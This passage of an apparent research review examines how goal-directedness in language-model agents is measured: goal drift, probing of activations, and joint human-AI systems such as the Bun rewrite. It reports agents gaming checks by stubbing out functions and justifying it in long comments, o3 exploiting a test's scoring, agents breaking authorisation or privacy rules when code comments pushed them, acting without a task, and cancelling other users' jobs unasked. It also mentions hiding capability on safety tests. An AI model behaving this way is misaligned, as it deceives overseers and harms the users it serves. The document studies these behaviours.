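| B, which measures badly | 15 cm | 16 cm | 16 cm | 1 |

The towers are equally tall, but only A could have built a taller one. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than chance, and a negative score means it did worse. A score above 1 means the tester has underestimated what the agent can do.

### Stacking blocks

Nobody can directly observe the score an agent would get by fully using its abilities, so Everitt and colleagues estimated it by testing the parts of a task separately. For the tower task, they used roughly the following procedure.

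1. Ask the model to estimate the height of a single block, and record its error. Each measurement is off by a random amount, typically a tenth of the block's height, but the model may measure as often as it likes.
2. Take the true heights of the blocks from the tower task and add to each one an error drawn at random from step 1.
3. Pick the two blocks that now seem tallest, and record their true combined height.
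4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the average.

They used four tasks, all in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks:

- building the tallest two-block tower, which requires gathering information;
- dividing blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible, which requires thinking through many arrangements;
- building the two equal towers step by step, while one action in five goes wrong at random and excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt;
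- doing the same without knowing the heights in advance.

In March and April 2025, researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task and setting. Most of the models used less than their full ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using all of it, and may have fallen short only on the two tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking more.

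The scores also differed from plain performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement when that was all they had to do, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement, so they scored lower for goal-directedness. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes on the same task yet scored very high, because they built about as well as when building was their only task. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across the four tasks, and mostly held in a further test of whether a model would rebuild a tower of 15 blocks after it fell. This is some evidence that the measure captures a lasting trait of a model.

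Everitt and colleagues also changed the instructions for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the measuring task. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it performed far below what its measured ability allowed, which is a little surprising because they also describe it as close to fully goal-directed on this task.

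The method assumes that a model gives a short, separate task its full effort. If it doesn't, the estimate of its ability will be too low and its goal-directedness will look too high. A model could also score low because it doesn't see how the parts fit together. Everitt and colleagues checked the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although on three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. The researchers excluded runs that a model didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps. These were occasional and came mostly from the smaller models, but some may have been the least goal-directed.

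The score measures how fully a model pursues the goal in its instructions, whatever else it may be pursuing. A low score therefore doesn't show that the model has no goals or is lazy. Developers may also train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model that measures each block only once may be giving up some accuracy for brevity. Everitt and colleagues compare this to people and animals, which always weigh a goal against others such as saving energy.

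The commentary *GDM paper* (GDM is Google DeepMind) objects that the test was too easy when it appeared. Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 scored over 95 per cent, and even GPT-4 scored over 70, so the test can hardly show whether later models are more goal-directed. The commentary also points out that the method works only for tasks that divide cleanly into parts whose results predict the result of the whole. It suggests using the method instead to detect when a model is holding back. A model that normally uses its full ability but scores low on a safety test may be hiding what it can do, or the testers may have failed to draw out its abilities.

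All eight models are now old, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on models from 2026. Planning ability has improved a great deal since then. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave language models 360 new planning problems based on those of an international competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, the best conventional planning program solved 234, and GPT-3.5, one of the models in the block study, solved none. Greater ability doesn't automatically raise a model's goal-directedness score, because it raises both the model's likely performance and the standard used to judge that performance. But a current model could probably stack five blocks about as well as anyone can, so a new test would need harder tasks to reveal any gap between ability and performance.

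### Acting without a task

More recent experiments have tested whether an agent's actions depend on its task at all. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took moments from the middle of recorded runs in a simulated household, a simulated science laboratory and a simulated online shop. They replaced the task description with "xxxx" and left the history, the current observation and the available actions unchanged. The model could then either act or ask what the task was.

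All five models tested often acted even when the task was missing. GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 81 per cent of its responses in the household, 37 per cent in the laboratory and 95 per cent in the shop. In the household, it acted 99.7 per cent of the time when there was an obvious next step, such as putting down an object it had just carried to a shelf, but only 28.9 per cent of the time when it had a real choice to make. In some responses, models noted that the task was missing but went ahead anyway.

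Carrying on can be reasonable. Someone who finds a half-packed box, for example, might guess that it needs packing. But in the shop, the obvious next step was often to buy the product on the screen, which is hard to defend when the agent doesn't know what the user wanted and its instructions allow it to ask.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the task with a different one for which the next recorded action was wrong. They trained seven smaller open models on recorded runs and gave them this test at several stages of training. In most settings, the models repeated the recorded action more often as training went on. The models also put less weight, called attention, on the words of the task and more on the current observation. One model correctly restated its new task, which was to put two cellphones in a safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

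This resembles Adams's experiment on rats, in which extra practice made lever-pressing less sensitive to whether the rat still wanted the food. Adams changed the value of an outcome, whereas Liu and colleagues changed an instruction, but in both cases training made the behaviour more fluent and less dependent on its goal. Ordinary test scores would not reveal this, since the habitual action is usually right.

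Liu and colleagues partly counteracted the effect by adding a penalty during training if the recorded response came to depend less on having the right task than it had at the start. For the model Qwen3-8B, the penalty raised average success on unfamiliar tasks from 42.5 to 47.6 per cent. They didn't train any of the largest commercial models, so it is uncertain whether the same process explains GPT-5.6-Sol's behaviour.

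### GPT-OSS-20B in a grid

Arghal and colleagues showed GPT-OSS-20B the whole map of its grid because a tester has fewer explanations to rule out when an agent can see everything it needs. They had found that language-model agents, including leading ones, did badly when they could see only part of a grid, and often retraced their steps. This made it hard to tell a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness.

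With the full map, the agent usually made an optimal move, but less often on harder grids. The share of optimal moves fell from 97 per cent on 7-by-7 grids to 79 per cent on 15-by-15 grids, and from 100 per cent with no inner walls to 67 per cent in mazes. Arghal and colleagues then changed the grids without changing their difficulty, by reflecting them, rotating them, flipping them along the diagonal, or swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference.

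This is some evidence that the agent was responding to the goal and not to an incidental feature such as a favourite corner. The evidence is weaker if the goals in the original grids already lay equally often in every direction, because a preference for one corner would then have helped as often as it hurt, and the average would have stayed the same.

The next tests added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Fewer than 3 per cent of its moves were suboptimal, but 75 per cent of those went toward the key. In another set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67 per cent of those runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model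 learned from its training data that keys mean progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal didn't always override this.

Even a small distraction like a useless key makes it harder to describe the agent's goal simply. "Reach the goal square" predicts nearly all of the agent's moves, but "reach the goal square, and collect keys if they are nearby" predicts slightly more.

### Looking for the goal inside the agent

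Arghal and colleagues also examined the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes for each input. They trained probes, which are small separate classifiers, to predict from these activations whether each square of the grid held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing.

A probe that could learn curved boundaries between categories identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly, and up to 76 per cent on 11 by 11 grids, where a simpler linear probe identified only 39 per cent. The first probe's map was blurred, with several neighbouring squares marked as the goal, but its estimated positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps from the true ones. The map showed walls much less clearly.

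The researchers then worked out the best moves on this inner map and compared them with the agent's actions. On average, 82.5 per cent of its actions were best moves on the inner map, but about 87 per cent were best moves on the real grid. The real grid therefore predicted the agent's actions better than the map it supposedly held.

The agent's mistakes are more informative. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were right on the inner map. On an unrelated map, roughly a quarter to a half of all moves would be right by chance, because two of the four directions usually lead toward a goal in an open grid and only one does in a maze. The higher figure supports the researchers' view that many errors came from an imprecise picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. When they allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, the inner map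 explained more of the agent's moves than the real grid did. This is weaker evidence, because allowing more positions makes more moves count as correct.

Another probe predicted up to ten of the agent's next moves at once. Using activations recorded after the model had reasoned in words but before it acted, the probe got the first move right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent using activations from before the reasoning and 25 per cent for random guessing. For longer plans, the activations from before the reasoning gave better predictions, with the first five moves all correct in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. The inner map also became less accurate after reasoning, falling from 75 to 60 per cent. Reasoning seems to shift what the network represents from the general layout toward the next step. Random guessing is a low standard,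 however, because paths through a grid often continue in a straight line, and a probe that had learned only this would beat it easily.

None of these results shows that the network uses the map. To test that, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the activations with ones from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. If the network relied on the replaced activations, its moves should have changed to suit the other grid. Replacing a single layer at the places where the probes had read the map had no useful effect. The agent's moves changed only when the researchers replaced all the layers together, either at the words describing the grid or just before the answer. Replacing every layer at the words describing the grid is close to giving the model a different grid to read, so it doesn't reveal much about a separate inner map.

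The goal counts as explicit only if the agent uses the map to choose its moves, and the replacement experiments, which the researchers call preliminary, haven't established that it does. The probes also don't show that the model treats the square as its goal. They show that the model encodes the square's location, and they would presumably find the square just as well if the instructions were to stay away from it.

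### Weights and activations

Two other attempts to detect goals from networks' internals seem to contradict each other. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) trained a classifier that could separate systems that were more goal-directed, by their definition, from those that were less so. Rajcic and Søgaard found that a classifier could not even tell which of two tasks a network had learned.

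Xu and Rivera start from the idea that a goal-directed policy is one that somebody would be likely to get by choosing a reward and then finding a good policy for it. They compare how probable the policy is if someone produces it in this way with how probable it is if someone picks a policy at random:

G(π) = P(π | chosen for a reward) / P(π | chosen at random)

If half of the policies come from each source, a classifier can estimate this ratio. If it assigns an 80 per cent probability that a policy came from a reward, that policy has G = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. In another version, Xu and Rivera compare ordinary rewards with sparse ones, which are close to zero in most situations. They expect policies for sparse rewards to be more far-sighted, because the system has to look further ahead to find a substantial reward.

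The first test used 10,000 small artificial decision problems, each with ten states and four actions. The best sign that a policy had been optimized for a reward was that it stayed in the same state less often. These policies also tended to reach states with more options, which fits earlier theoretical work on why capable agents might seek power.

They then tested a language model, Llama-2-7B. They trained some copies on mathematics problems using the errors on every token (roughly, every word), and others using the errors on just one random token in each text. The classifier learned to distinguish the two kinds by their activations. It also worked on copies trained on a different set of mathematics problems, and it placed copies trained on ten tokens per text between the two kinds.

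The classifier clearly detected something about how the copies had been trained, but it is much less certain that this was goal-directedness. A reward that comes only at the end of a long task may well encourage planning, but it isn't obvious why training a model to copy one token of a worked solution, instead of all of them, would make it plan further ahead. Xu and Rivera present the two kinds of training as analogous and call their evidence preliminary. Their experiment doesn't test whether the copies trained on one token behaved in a more goal-directed way.

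Rajcic and Søgaard, who deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively, trained up to 1,000 small networks. Each network learned to separate two clouds of points in one of two artificial tasks, which differed in where the clouds were. They then used linear and non-linear probes to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. With enough networks for a fair test, the probes did no better than chance. They conclude that goals aren't directly encoded in a network, because many different sets of weights can achieve the same goal.

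That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. A network's weights determine everything it does, so if the two groups of networks sort the same points differently, the difference must be in their weights. Someone could probably identify a network's task by running it on a few points. The probes' failure shows that the difference is hard to find by looking at raw weights. This is to be expected because, for example, reordering the hidden units in a network with a hidden layer can make the list of weights look quite different without changing what the network does.

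The experiments also test different claims.

| Experiment | What the probe reads | Networks | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajcic and Søgaard | Weights | Up to 1,000, trained separately | Which task the network learned |
| Xu and Rivera | Activations | Copies of one model after further training | How the copy was trained |
| Arghal and colleagues | Activations | One | Where things are in the current grid, and the next moves |

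Reading a model's weights tests whether training has left a recognisable and lasting trace of a goal. It can't reveal a goal that a user has just typed, because a prompt changes only the model's activations. Reading activations tests whether the model is currently keeping track of something, but success may provide no evidence about what the model would pursue under other instructions.

The difference in the number of networks probably matters as much. If separately trained networks carry out the same task in different ways, a probe has to find a code that they all share, whereas a probe for a single model only has to learn that model's code, and copies of one model already have much in common. Rajcic and Søgaard's result is therefore a good reason to doubt that anyone will build a universal goal detector for weights, but it isn't evidence against the map that Arghal and colleagues found.

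### Keeping a goal over a long run

All these tests treat the goal as fixed, but an agent that works for hours could start with one goal and end with another. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, use the term "goal drift" for an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time. They put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The models then received news reports and emails that pushed them toward the other goal but contained no direct order to change.

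The main drift score is the share of the budget that the agent put into the right stocks in an undisturbed run, minus the share it put into them under pressure. An agent whose share falls from 80 to 60 per cent scores 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. Telling the agent that the stated goal was its "one and only goal" reduced drift sharply.

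A harder version told the agent to make money for a while and then return to cutting emissions. This tested whether an instrumental goal, pursued only as a means to another, would take over. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after making money for 64 simulated quarters, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Agents were more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones.

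To check whether the agents were simply losing track of early instructions, Arike and colleagues replaced the money-making period with meaningless filler of the same length. The agents mostly drifted much less. When the agent's earlier replies were instead replaced with random text, drift grew with the number of such replies. This suggests the agents were imitating their own past behaviour, much as the models in Liu and colleagues' tests continued whatever the context suggested. Most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

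*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the original pressure, they all kept to the profit goal for 30 steps with only minor fluctuations. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Several adopted its drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across versions of this test. This is a practical concern wherever one agent continues another's work.

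Some of this drift may have been misunderstanding, since an agent that misreads its instructions gets the same drift score as one that abandons them. Agents often put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the old ones. GPT-5-mini largely stopped doing this when its instructions made clear that the whole budget counted, including stocks it already held.

A low drift score isn't necessarily good either. In another simulation, Menon and colleagues told agents running an emergency room to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Most of the newer models kept doing so, even when messages from the administration and the deaths of critically ill patients in the queue pushed them to prioritize by medical need.

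Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, studied this kind of conflict in programming. Each agent had to complete 12 coding tasks while following a rule in its instructions, such as not rechecking a user's authorisation, to save time. Comments in the code argued against the rule. GPT-5 mini broke the authorisation rule in none of its ten runs at the start, but in all ten by the ninth task. There was little drift when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed both rules, but both models tended to break a different rule, which forbade anonymising users' data, when the comments appealed to privacy. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, sometimes exposed private data that it had been instructed to protect.

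The agents changed in such a consistent direction that it is odd to say they lost their goal. They seem to have had other priorities from training, which they acted on once the comments gave them a reason. Some comments were also worded as compulsory legal notices, and an employee who found one might reasonably conclude that the instructions were out of date. But anyone who can edit the code can write such a comment, so Saebo and colleagues treat the behaviour as a security weakness.

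Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether an agent's failures point toward any goal at all. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and divided the error into a consistent part, called bias, and a part that changes from one attempt to the next, called variance:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

Incoherence is 0 for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time and close to 1 for a model whose attempts scatter around the right answer. On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, the models' errors became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or acted. The same pattern appeared when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so the fact that harder questions take longer doesn't fully explain it. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions and more incoherent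 on the hardest ones, though the second result was less clear.

Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of future AI systems will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, an agent that has a stable goal but is unreliable at achieving it will also fail differently each time, so incoherent errors don't show that an agent lacks a stable goal. Incoherent errors on most tasks also don't rule out consistent errors on a few. For example, METR found one task on which o3 exploited the scoring in every run, and an error like that is almost all bias.

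## When a person and a machine form one goal-directed system

Researchers usually test language-model agents without human help, but people who use them at work tend to stay involved by setting the task, reading some of the output and stepping in when something goes wrong. An agent that fails in a different way each time may therefore still be part of a human-machine system that reliably finishes the job. Researchers in cognitive systems engineering, a branch of human factors research that Erik Hollnagel and David Woods began in the early 1980s, have long asked whether such a combined system has a goal.

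### Joint cognitive systems

In *Cognitive Technologies*, an article from the mid-1980s, Woods describes a cognitive system as goal-directed. Such a system uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to monitor, plan and change its actions in pursuit of its goals. People fit this description, and some programs may too. Woods adds a third kind, a person and a machine combined in a single system, which Hollnagel and Woods called a joint cognitive system.

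Linköping University defines a joint cognitive system more broadly, as any two or more systems considered together, at least one of which is a cognitive system by itself. According to the University of St Andrews' *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, a person alone is therefore not a joint system, but a person using an artefact or a group of people is.

The requirements for being "cognitive" also loosened. The early definition required a system to have knowledge that it uses for planning, which is close to the representation account of goals. Hollnagel and Woods later defined a joint system by what it does rather than what it is, and required only that it perform in an orderly way and control its actions, which is nearer the tendency account. Linköping University adds that it makes practical sense to describe cognitive systems as if they had a goal, which roughly matches the prediction account.

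Woods's main example is a joint system that works badly. A company builds a diagnostic program that is usually right, but gives little thought to the person who will use it. The program asks the user for data and proposes a solution, which the user accepts or rejects. This makes the user an interface between the machine and the world. The user is responsible for the outcome but may be afraid to overrule the program, and may lose the skill needed to notice its mistakes.

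In Woods's view, an effective joint system should perform better than either the person or the machine could alone. A pair can fail this test and still be a joint system, since Woods also notes that a pair can do worse than its machine. Suppose, for example, that a program is right 90 per cent of the time. The user wrongly rejects a tenth of its correct answers, catches half of its wrong ones, and solves half of the rejected cases unaided. The pair is then right in 81 per cent of cases by accepting a correct answer and in another 7 per cent by replacing a rejected one, for a total of 88 per cent, which is slightly worse than the program alone. If the user wrongly rejected only 2 per cent of the correct answers, the total would be 91.6 per cent.

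### House builders and livers

Flint reaches a similar idea in *The ground of optimization* without requiring any cognition. The essay describes a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, power, materials, a blueprint and a reason to build. If someone removes a few walls overnight, the builders rebuild them the next day. The chamber tends toward a finished house from any arrangement of living builders and usable materials, so the whole chamber is an optimizing system. It would not recover if someone thoroughly scrambled its atoms, because no builders would be left to make repairs.

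Flint draws the system's boundary more widely than Hollnagel and Woods do. Flint's system is the whole chamber, including the bricks as well as the builders, whereas a joint cognitive system consists of people and their artefacts and acts on an environment outside it.

Daniel Filan, who used the bottle cap to test definitions of optimization, also asked whether a person's liver is an optimizer. Someone who works to make money would stop earning if their liver failed, so some definitions might count the liver as working toward a high bank balance. Flint answers that the person and the economy together are an optimizing system, and that the question of which part does the optimizing has no answer in general. It is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting, or whether the fuel pump is what moves a car.

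This answer is right about livers but incomplete for builders. Both are necessary, but a liver does nothing different when a customer refuses to pay, while a builder who finds a wall missing starts to replace it, which brings the house closer to completion. So even if no single part does all the optimizing, we can still ask which parts help to correct which errors. When the system is a person and a machine, we can often answer quite specifically.

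### The argument from recovery

The main argument for attributing a goal to the pair starts from the tendency account.

1. A system has a goal to the extent that it reaches the same end despite disturbances.
2. Some pairs recover from disturbances that neither partner could handle alone.
3. So the pair has the goal to a greater extent than either partner does, and anyone who considers only one partner will underestimate how reliably the goal will be reached.

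A household with a thermostat is a simple example of such a system. If a window blows open at night, the thermostat turns on the heating while everyone is asleep. If the thermostat's switch sticks on, somebody wakes up sweating and turns the heating off. The house stays comfortable through both events, though neither the people nor the thermostat could have handled both alone.

In this case one partner or the other can handle each disturbance alone, so the pair can handle only what its members could handle separately. The argument is stronger when a recovery needs both partners, for instance because only the person can see the problem and only the machine can reach it. In both cases the second premise is an empirical claim, and researchers can test it by removing each partner in turn and seeing which recoveries stop.

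### Whether any tool would do

If a person using an artefact is a joint system, then so is someone cutting paper with scissors. Cognitive systems engineers accept this and have used scissors as an example, though the University of St Andrews notes that in practice they concentrate on joint systems with further characteristics. Still, such a broad definition makes the idea look empty, much as the tendency account looked empty once it applied to a marble in a bowl.

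One way to judge whether a person and a machine form a single goal-directed system is to look at which parts correct errors. When someone is cutting paper and it slips, the hand adjusts and the scissors do not. The scissors are necessary for the cutting, as the person's liver is, but neither corrects the cut. A thermostat corrects one kind of error, and a coding agent that reads error messages and changes its code corrects many kinds. The difference is one of degree, but it is enough to distinguish a person with scissors from an engineer with a coding agent.

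The philosopher Christian List (2021) makes a similar distinction in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. He suggests that some of the weaker AI systems, such as robotic floor cleaners, may be best viewed as advanced tools and not as autonomous agents. But List is asking which machines raise new moral questions, so his line between tools and agents depends partly on how much harm a machine could do by itself. A machine that is a tool in that sense can still correct errors on its owner's behalf.

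### Where the pair ends

The boundary of a joint system depends on its purpose and on what the analyst is studying, according to the University of St Andrews. An analyst interested in lane-keeping might study a driver and a car, while one interested in traffic jams would include all the other cars. If analysts choose the boundary, the system's goal may seem to be something they created by how they analyzed it, rather than a real feature of the system.

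The tendency account faced the same objection about its choice of variables, and the reply is similar. Analysts choose where to draw the system's boundary, but whether the system inside it recovers is a matter of fact. They can also choose badly. For example, an analyst who studied the builders without their blueprint could not explain why the replacement walls go where the old ones stood.

This allows more than one correct boundary. The builders are a goal-directed system, and so are the builders together with an architect who would redraw the plans if the ground turned out to be too soft. The larger system can recover from more disturbances, and its goal is slightly different, since it would accept a different house. One goal-directed system can contain another, so when a pair has a goal, its members or a larger system that includes the pair may have goals too.

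### Whether only the person has the goal

A more serious objection is that the householder wants a warm house and the thermostat is only a tool for getting one. Philosophers have had the same argument about companies. Someone who says that Microsoft intends to increase its profits may mean only that its managers, board members or shareholders intend this. List, drawing on earlier work with Philip Pettit, argues that some organised groups are agents in their own right.

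1. We cannot make sense of how certain organised groups behave without treating them as agents.
2. If we have to ascribe a property to something in order to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to believe that it really has that property.
3. So we have a provisional reason to believe that these groups really are agents.

The reason is provisional because a better theory might do without the ascription. For now, economists explain firms with the same rational-choice models they use for individuals, and List remarks that a profit-maximising firm may fit those models better than any human does.

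This resembles the prediction account but is stricter, because treating the group as an agent has to be indispensable for explaining its behaviour, not just useful. List therefore excludes many groups. The pedestrians on a street are not an agent. Nor are workers on strike or villagers who cooperate on a public project, even if they share an intention, because the individuals are still the ones acting. A group agent needs states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the ability to act on both. Its members may disagree strongly, as long as explaining the group's overall behaviour still requires treating it as one agent.

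Spiegel (2026) does not accept this account. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel contrasts it with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on how cooperation evolved and asks whether groups really exist.

List's three conditions do not require a group's members to be human. List also applies the conditions to robots, and suggests that group agency could count as a special case of artificial intelligence. A speaker at the University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* workshop (2025) asked whether a mixed group of people and AI systems can be blameworthy.

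But an engineer with one coding agent probably doesn't qualify as a group agent. We can explain what the two of them do by saying what the engineer wants and what the agent has been told. Attributing a third set of beliefs and desires to the pair explains nothing more. List's argument would be stronger for a large organisation in which many people and programs follow procedures that nobody fully understands.

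The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that a typical pair is an agent with desires of its own, but it is weaker against the argument from recovery. The householder's wish for warmth doesn't explain why the house stays warm overnight while the householder sleeps, since someone with the same wish and no thermostat would wake up cold. The wish explains which temperature the pair maintains, but not how reliably, which depends on the person and the device together.

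### Pointing at food

MEG, which measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does, can quantify this distinction. In an invented example, food is equally likely to be on the left or the right. A person can see it but not reach it, and a machine can move but not see. The person points to the correct side 90 per cent of the time. The machine goes to the indicated side 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the person is right.

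Applying the definition of MacDermott and colleagues, each partner scores 0.37 nats toward its immediate target, which for the person is pointing at the food and for the machine is following the signal:

0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 − ln ½ = 0.37

The machine reaches the food if both partners get it right or if both get it wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of the time. If an observer treats the pair as making one decision, about which side to end up on, the pair's score toward the food is

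0.82 × ln 0.82 + 0.18 × ln 0.18 − ln ½ = 0.22

The pair scores lower than either partner because both partners' mistakes lower its score. Still, neither partner could reach the food more often than chance without the other. The machine alone would find it half the time, and the person alone would have no influence on the outcome, so each would score 0.

Feedback improves the pair's performance. Suppose the person can see when the machine has arrived at the empty side, and then points again, with both partners' error rates unchanged. The pair now succeeds 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.82 = 97 per cent of the time and scores 0.55, which is more than either partner scores on a single try. The pair does better because it can now recover from a first error.

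The choice of boundary also affects the score. In the version without a second try, an observer could count the person's and the machine's decisions separately and measure how well the food explains both together. The same behaviour then scores 0.37 + 0.37 = 0.74 nats instead of 0.22. Part of the increase comes from the higher maximum, which is 1.39 nats for two decisions and 0.69 for one. But the score also rises from 32 to 53 per cent of the maximum, because the observer now uses the signal as evidence as well as the final position.

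None of this shows whether the machine is pursuing the food or merely following signals. As long as the person always wants the food, following the signal is the machine's best way to reach it, so the machine scores 0.37 toward the food too. Varying what the person wants separates the two goals. Suppose the person is equally likely to want the food or want to avoid it, and points to the preferred side 90 per cent of the time. The signal then carries no information about where the food is, and the machine's score for pursuing the food differs from its score for following signals.

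| System and possible goal | Person always wants the food | Person wants or avoids it equally often |
|---|---|---|
| Machine, toward the side the person points to | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Machine, toward the food | 0.37 | 0 |
| Pair as one decision, toward the food | 0.22 | 0 |
| Pair as one decision, toward what the person wants | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The last two rows support part of the objection that only the person has the goal. When the person's wish changes, the pair's destination changes, and an observer who didn't know the wish would see no goal in where the machine ends up. The machine helps reach the goal but doesn't influence what the goal is.

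### The rewriting of Bun

The rewrite of Bun, in which one engineer supervised copies of the model Claude for 11 days, is a real test case for the argument from recovery. Sumner recorded many of the problems and how they were fixed.

Sumner and Claude first spent about three hours deciding how patterns in the old language should carry over to the new one, and Claude wrote up their decisions as a guide. The main run started after a trial on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the code and two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. Sumner separated the roles on the grounds that whoever writes code wants it accepted.

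| What went wrong | What detected it | What put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Code that compiled but would have freed the same memory twice | A reviewing copy of Claude | Copies of Claude |
| About 16,000 compiler errors | The compiler | 64 copies of Claude working at once |
| Failures in 972 test files | Bun's test suite | Copies of Claude, which cut the number to 23 in two days |
| Agents disrupting one another's work through version control | Sumner | Claude, changing the workflow at Sumner's request |
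| Functions replaced by empty stand-ins | Sumner | A new rule from Sumner for the reviewing copies |

The agents and the automatic checks caught most of the errors in the code, while Sumner caught errors in how the agents were working. For example, Sumner had asked for every part of the program to compile, and some agents achieved this by replacing functions that wouldn't compile with stubs that did nothing. They also wrote long comments to justify these workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours. Until then, these agents had been successfully pursuing a goal that would not have led to a working program, and only Sumner had the larger goal in view.

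The test suite would presumably have exposed many of the stubs later, so Sumner may have mainly saved time rather than rescued the project. But the suite could only expose them if it ran, and before merging the new code, Sumner checked that the tests were running and that nothing was skipping them. This was a sensible thing for a person to check, given how readily o3 exploited the scoring in METR's tests.

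By the standard used for the liver, the compiler and the test suite belong to the joint system because their output depends on what is wrong with the code and guides the repair. The rented server doesn't belong to it because, although its crashes stopped the work several times, it did nothing to bring the program closer to completion.

The tests also limited what the system could correct, because it could not recover from an error that no test, reviewer or person could detect. Sumner reports 19 known regressions (things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one), all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a necessary step was inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished builds, so the program worked when developers tested it but failed for users.

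The fixed tests and short schedule probably also helped by limiting how much the target could change during the eleven-day rewrite. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how rewrites usually overrun because engineers keep adding features to the original program, so an estimate of nine months can turn into two years or more.

The claim that neither partner could have managed alone is better supported for Sumner than for the agents. Sumner says the team would never have taken on the rewrite by hand, which is fairly good evidence. There is no direct evidence about the agents, because nobody ran the same workflows without a supervisor. Their version-control clashes suggest that this particular arrangement would have failed, but a different arrangement or a later model might have caught the problem. Willison (2026), a programmer, calls the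 project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", and much of that sophistication lay in how Sumner set up the work. Sumner works for Claude's maker, so an independent account would be useful.

The goal came from Sumner and changed during the work. At first Sumner wanted to find out whether the model could do the job, and didn't expect it to succeed. A few days later, with much of the test suite passing, Sumner decided to merge the result. The agents' work supplied the evidence for that decision, but deciding whether to merge wasn't part of any agent's loop.

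Sumner, the agents and the tests therefore made up one goal-directed system on the tendency account, with a working version of Bun in Rust as its target. They were probably not a group agent in List's sense, because Sumner's intentions and the instructions given to each copy of Claude explain what happened, and there seems to be no need to posit a further agent.

### Directed parts without a directed whole

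The copies of Claude that rewrote Bun shared a supervisor and a set of tests, but agents that work for different people may share neither. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two ways of serving several users who need the same limited resource. Either one agent, the coordinator, handled everyone's requests, or each user had a separate agent and the agents could message one another. The study covered 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, and the teams of separate agents did worse than the coordinator in all four settings.

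In one setting, between four and sixteen researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents completed work worth 30 per cent of the best possible total, while a single Opus 5 coordinator reached 64 per cent. Many agents never did anything, and the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that acted fell from 82 to 25 per cent as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. Agents from some models often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, and the runs in which this happened usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario.

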